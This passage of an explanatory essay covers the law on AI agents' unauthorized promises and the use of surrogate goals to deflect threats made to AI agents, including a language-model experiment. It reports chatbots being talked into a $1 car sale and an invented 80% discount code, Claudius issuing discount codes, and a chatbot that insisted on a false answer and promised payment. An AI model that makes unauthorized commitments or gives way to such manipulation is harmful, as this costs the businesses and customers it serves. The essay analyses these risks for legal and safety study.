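Strictly speaking, a program cannot be an agent in American law because it is not a person. Helms and colleagues explain that courts can instead treat it as an instrument of whoever uses it, and ask much the same question about what outsiders could reasonably believe. They cite an example from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, in which a man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop that bills him. When the dog starts going on its own, the owner still has to pay, because the shopkeeper could not have known that the owner hadn't sent it.

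A human agent who overspends may owe the principal the difference, but an AI agent has no money to pay it. The loss therefore falls on the company or the outsider, unless the company can recover it from the software's supplier.

In 2023 a customer told a car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Helms and colleagues think there is almost no chance that a court would enforce the deal, because the customer acted in bad faith and nobody could reasonably have taken the offer seriously. They are less sure how a court would rule if a customer had offered the sticker price.

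Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026, which may not be true, about a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, and the chatbot made up a code for it. The checkout rejected the code, but the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. If the story is accurate, the checkout blocked the discount, as a fixed price rule is meant to, but the owner still had a dispute about what the chatbot had promised.

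Apparent authority can also matter when an agent has a means of payment. Goodwin notes that under American consumer credit card rules, a payment counts as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably includes payments by an AI agent that goes beyond its owner's instructions.

### Recent rulings and rules

In October 2025, *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems. A court has since ruled on a similar question, and several recent sets of rules are also relevant.

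The ruling came from the Hangzhou Internet Court in China in December 2025. A man named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou, which he did, for 9,999 yuan.

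He lost. The court held that the chatbot was not a legal person and so could not make a promise or act as the company's agent. According to the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, 2026), the court added that the company had not used the chatbot to convey any decision to pay, that people could not yet reasonably rely on such promises, and that the company had never indicated that it would be bound by the chatbot's output. These reasons resemble the test for apparent authority because they concern the company's conduct and what an outsider could reasonably believe.

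Liang's negligence claim also failed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the company had displayed prominent notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. It had also taken standard technical steps to improve accuracy, and Liang had not proved any loss. The court had not published the full judgment when CTILS described it.

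The Hangzhou ruling may offer little protection to a company whose AI agent negotiates on its behalf. The chatbot Liang used answered questions on any subject, unlike Air Canada's, which explained the airline's own fares. The Hangzhou company was not using its chatbot to convey its decisions, whereas a manufacturer that tells suppliers to negotiate with its AI purchasing agent is doing so.

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A company there could not use the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, though it could still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame someone else. The statute does not specify when an AI agent's promise becomes a contract.

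Britain's consumer regulator, the CMA, takes a similar view. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company provided it. The guidance covers consumer law, so it would not decide a dispute between the manufacturer and a supplier.

A model law that the United Nations trade law commission adopted in 2024 deals with contracts more directly. It attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and an unexpected outcome does not by itself release the user (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under an optional article, however, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The model law applies only in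 countries that enact it.

Under that article, a company that has repeatedly seen its agent make unauthorized promises might struggle to show that it could not have expected another one. Anthropic would have had this difficulty with Claudius's discounts.

### What a notice of limited authority does

Helms and colleagues advise companies to state expressly that a chatbot cannot bind them to a contract. The manufacturer could publish a notice beside its purchasing agent's address: "This assistant can discuss orders but cannot agree to them. Only a signed purchase order commits the company." A supplier who had read this could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the agent could order $30,000 worth of boxes.

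A would-be threatener who read the notice would also learn that the agent cannot commit the company to anything and, if the notice said so, that it cannot make payments. But a threatener has to see the notice before sending the threat, while a supplier only has to see it before relying on the deal. A notice in the agent's first reply may therefore come too late to deter a blackmailer, even if it is early enough to defeat a supplier's legal claim.

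A blackmailer must also believe the notice to be deterred by it. If he doesn't, he will send his threat anyway, much as robbers may have disbelieved the signs in Florida's convenience stores. Convincing him may take the kind of technical proof described earlier. A court can hold the notice against a supplier even if he dismissed it as standard wording, because he was still warned.

The company also has to act consistently with its notice. If it regularly honors the agent's unauthorized promises, suppliers may reasonably conclude that the notice is a formality, and a threatener who hears about this will probably conclude the same.

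Suppliers need to know how to get a binding order, but if a notice names the finance director as the person who signs, a blackmailer also learns whom to threaten. Referring suppliers to a purchase order form avoids naming her.

A notice about the chatbot's authority would not have helped Air Canada much, because Moffatt's claim did not depend on the chatbot having authority. A notice that its answers might be wrong would have been more relevant, as it was in Hangzhou. But Helms and colleagues point out that such warnings may defeat the purpose of a chatbot, which is to spare staff from answering routine questions. Hinojosa argues that courts should not let companies use boilerplate disclaimers to escape liability, particularly when the chatbot is an official customer service channel.

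Businesses that trade regularly could settle the matter in a contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this, though the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them. They let the parties list the automated systems they may use and limit what those systems do. One option defines any action outside the limits as an "unexpected outcome", and the parties can then agree who bears the loss. A signed limit is better protection than a notice that a supplier may not have read. But it applies only to companies that have signed, so it would not apply to a blackmailer.

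### Promises made under threat

Suppose the person threatening the smear campaign demands a three-year supply contract instead of money, and the purchasing agent agrees. Even if the agent appeared to have authority, the company could usually get out of the contract. Courts in most countries let a victim set aside a promise made under an unlawful threat, or *duress*. In England and the United States, they generally ask whether the threat was improper and whether the victim had a reasonable alternative to giving in. A threat to spread false stories about poisoned children unless the company signs is clearly improper. To enforce the promise, the blackmailer would also have to identify himself in court, where the company could show his messages.

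How a court would apply the duress rule is less clear when the threat was made to an AI agent and no person at the company saw it, because duress traditionally concerns pressure on a human being. A court would probably treat a threat to the agent as a threat to the company. Otherwise, it would be holding the company to the agent's promise while ignoring the threat the blackmailer used to obtain it.

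The company can't claim duress just because a supplier bargained hard. If a supplier wins the $30,000 order by warning that it will sell its last boxes to a competitor, the threat is lawful, and whether the company has to pay may depend on the agent's apparent authority. The case is less clear if a supplier threatens to withhold deliveries it already owes unless the agent accepts a higher price. Whether that is duress may depend on how easily the company could have bought the boxes elsewhere.

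Apparent authority can matter even when someone has tricked the agent, although a court is unlikely to help the person who did it. The company still has to discover and prove the trick, and the person claiming the benefit may be innocent. In Anthropic's shop, some customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, which others then used. A customer who ordered with such a code in good faith would have a stronger claim than the person who tricked Claudius into issuing it.

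A claim of duress is much less useful once the blackmailer has the money. If the agent could send $100,000 in cryptocurrency to an anonymous account, the company might be entitled to recover it but not know whom to sue.

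## Surrogate goals, which give threateners a harmless target

An agent with the power to pay can still protect its principal from the harm that follows a refusal. One way is to give the agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that the principal doesn't care about but a threatener can target instead of something the principal values.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn $100 instead. The agent is as likely to give in to this threat as to the original one, and carrying it out costs Alice the same. But if the agent refuses, she burns the $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

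In the poison example, the manufacturer's agent would take a threat to burn $10,000 as seriously as a threat to run the smear campaign, which would cost the blackmailer the same amount. Suppose the agent gives in 40% of the time. Without a surrogate goal, the company pays $100,000 in those cases and suffers $300,000 of harm in the rest, an average loss of $220,000 per threat. With a surrogate goal, it loses only the payments, an average of $40,000. The blackmailer expects to gain $29,000 either way. If the agent always paid, the surrogate goal would save nothing, because the blackmailer would never carry out a threat.

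### From a platinum sphere to a general theory

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named it the following year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. He imagined an agent that wants to survive and also comes to care strongly that no one makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can threaten to make the sphere instead.

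Baumann chose something so rare because the agent should not spend effort on its surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. The surrogate goal also must be separate from what the agent already values. Preventing murder would be a poor choice, since a death threat would target both goals.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a more general version. In its setting, principals send representatives to bargain but cannot predict what the representatives will do. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off, whatever would have happened otherwise.

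In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give it up. Normally each commission would send an army, because doing so is better for its country whatever the other country does. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

The parliaments can instead tell the commissions to send only a political leader and to treat a clash between the two leaders' demands as if it were as bad as the war. Each pair in the table lists Aliceland's payoff first and Bobbesia's second.

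| What the commissions choose | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions must assume without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that when both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3. This assumes that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country also has to make its new instructions depend on the other adopting matching ones, or it could face an army without having one of its own.

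The countries do not need to agree on who would have won the desert, which helps because each side may expect the other to back down. Neither would then see any benefit in settling the matter at random, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In their randomly generated games, safe Pareto improvements were substantially more common when the players could also commit to paying each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) extends the idea to programs that renegotiate whenever their original choices would have led to a wasteful outcome.

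A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement that Bob can make by himself, because only his agent needs new instructions. Alice can keep threatening the advertisements if she prefers.

### Teaching language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the goal of preventing threateners from burning money. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

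The models could only give in or refuse. The researchers measured how often each model gave in across 20 answers per scenario. They wanted a model with the surrogate goal to give in to the burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat.

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt this one. Another was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples. In one version, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to answer burning threats with the responses it had already given to the matching ordinary threats. They also designed a method with three steps, each in a separate conversation:

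1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the matching ordinary threat. ScamCo's threat to burn money becomes a threat to spread rumors.
3. The model decides how to respond to the rewritten threat, without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals. If the first step found no burning threat, it responds to the original message.

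Separate conversations ensure that the model isn't told the threat is harmless before it decides. A model given this information might refuse more often because its user had nothing to lose. CaMeL hides outside messages from the model that plans payments, whereas this method shows the model the threat and hides only the fact that it is harmless.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed the responses to ordinary threats, while the simple prompt changed them considerably.

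The researchers then looked for side effects. An agent that cares about money being burned might, for example, waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning although nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models could reason before answering and by more than 10 when they could not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points.

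The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores, and the researchers favored the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

These numbers do not describe current models, since the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are also old. In the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. A newer model might follow the simple prompt much better, or it might refuse to give in to any threat, which would make the comparison meaningless.

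The experiment's scenarios also specified which threat ScamCo made, so they cannot show whether a real threatener would switch from rumors to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also note that real targets have more than two options. For example, if Bob would normally answer hostile advertisements with a positive campaign of his own, it is unclear what his agent should do when Alice threatens to burn money.

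### Giving in to pointless threats

In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats at the same rate as ordinary ones. A pointless threat is a threat to do something that neither the user nor the agent has reason to mind, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models learned this behavior from their training text. When someone in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, the other person probably has some reason to want to stop it.

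The researchers therefore told the models never to give in to silly or ineffective threats and always to give in to highly effective ones, with examples of each. These instructions partly determined how often the models gave in during the main experiment, so the results do not show how often an ordinary business agent would give in.

An agent that gives in to pointless threats is more dangerous to its owner than one with a surrogate goal, because a threatener can choose a threat that takes almost no effort or money to carry out. This weakness matters much less if the agent has no access to money, because it cannot pay even if it takes a pointless threat seriously.

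### Removing the harm or removing the payment

Separation lowers the chance of payment, while a surrogate goal keeps that chance the same and removes the harm when the agent refuses. In the poison example, a company with a surrogate goal loses an average of $40,000 per threat, while a company that has made payment impossible loses $300,000 whenever a blackmailer threatens it anyway. Separation is better only if it prevents more than about 87% of threats. If each payment encourages further demands that bring its full cost to $250,000, the surrogate goal costs an average of $100,000 per threat, and separation is better if it prevents more than two thirds of threats.

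The main objection to surrogate goals is that the principal still pays whenever the agent concedes. Baumann acknowledges this, and adds that successful extortion may make a malicious agent more powerful. A surrogate goal also doesn't help against software that sends empty threats to a million companies, because the sender was never going to cause any harm, whereas an agent that cannot pay at least keeps the principal's money.

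A surrogate goal also doesn't work if the threatener profits from the harm. If Alice's advertisements would win her Bob's customers, burning $100 is a poor substitute for running them.

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that surrogate goals, unlike a commitment never to give in, do not hurt the threatener. Baumann gives a practical reason to avoid hurting threateners, even for a target that doesn't care about their welfare. Threateners who lose income when targets become harder to extort may punish those targets to deter others from following them, and they would aim the punishment at something the targets really value. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a target with a surrogate goal doesn't have to work out how strong the threatener's bargaining position is. If the target instead offered to pay the threatener to leave it alone, it would have to guess the right amount.

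A surrogate goal can also help the threatener too much. Someone who threatens to burn money needs no fake accounts and probably runs less risk of arrest than someone who threatens to accuse a company of poisoning children. If this cuts the cost of making the threat from $5,000 to $1,000, the blackmailer needs only a 10% chance of payment to break even, instead of 13.6%. A company that pays 12% of the time would then attract threats. Its agent could restore the old threshold by taking the threat seriously only if the blackmailer would burn about $14,600 instead of $10,000.

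### Why a threatener might not switch

Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares about the burning money, just as a threatener has to believe that a separated agent cannot pay. If Alice doubts the surrogate goal, she threatens the advertisements, and the agent responds as it would have without the goal, so Bob is no worse off for having adopted it. By contrast, a company that has cut off all payment and isn't believed has lost the option of paying.

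Ordinary behavior provides little evidence of a surrogate goal. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually judge what an agent values by what it spends effort on. For example, they infer that an agent cares about survival if it often acts to avoid death. But a well-designed agent does nothing about its surrogate goal until someone makes a threat. It could spend some resources on the goal to convince observers, though this would waste the principal's money.

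In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise to disarm. Bob's promise is harder to check. If his agent refuses when Alice threatens to burn $100, she cannot tell whether it would also have refused if she had threatened the advertisements. She would need many trials, like the 20 answers per scenario in the experiment.

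Bob also has a reason to cheat. Once refusing does him no harm, he wants his agent to refuse every threat to burn money. If Alice expects this, she will go back to threatening the advertisements. The three-step method could help, because an agent that always rewrites a burning threat as an ordinary one before deciding cannot easily treat the two differently. If Alice could verify that the agent runs this program, she would have good reason to believe in the surrogate goal. Bob could still switch to a model that is more likely to refuse threats in general, but it would also refuse her ordinary threats more often.

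Even if Alice believes that the agent treats both threats equally, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the advertisements. But a threatener who ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, would then be refused more often and do more real harm. Alice may also have already paid for the advertisements without Bob knowing, in which case running them costs her less than burning another $100. To allow for this, Bob can make the harmless threat more attractive, but he will then probably face more threats.

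In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni warns that AI systems or the people supervising them might lock in other commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. A company that cuts its agent off from the money could do this by accident. The agent can no longer concede, so a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening to burn money in front of it. He may instead threaten the finance director with the smear campaign, since the director does not care whether the blackmailer burns his money. To keep the harmless target, the company would have to give the surrogate goal to whatever controls the payments. That would be practical if software controls them but, as Baumann recognizes, very hard if a person does.
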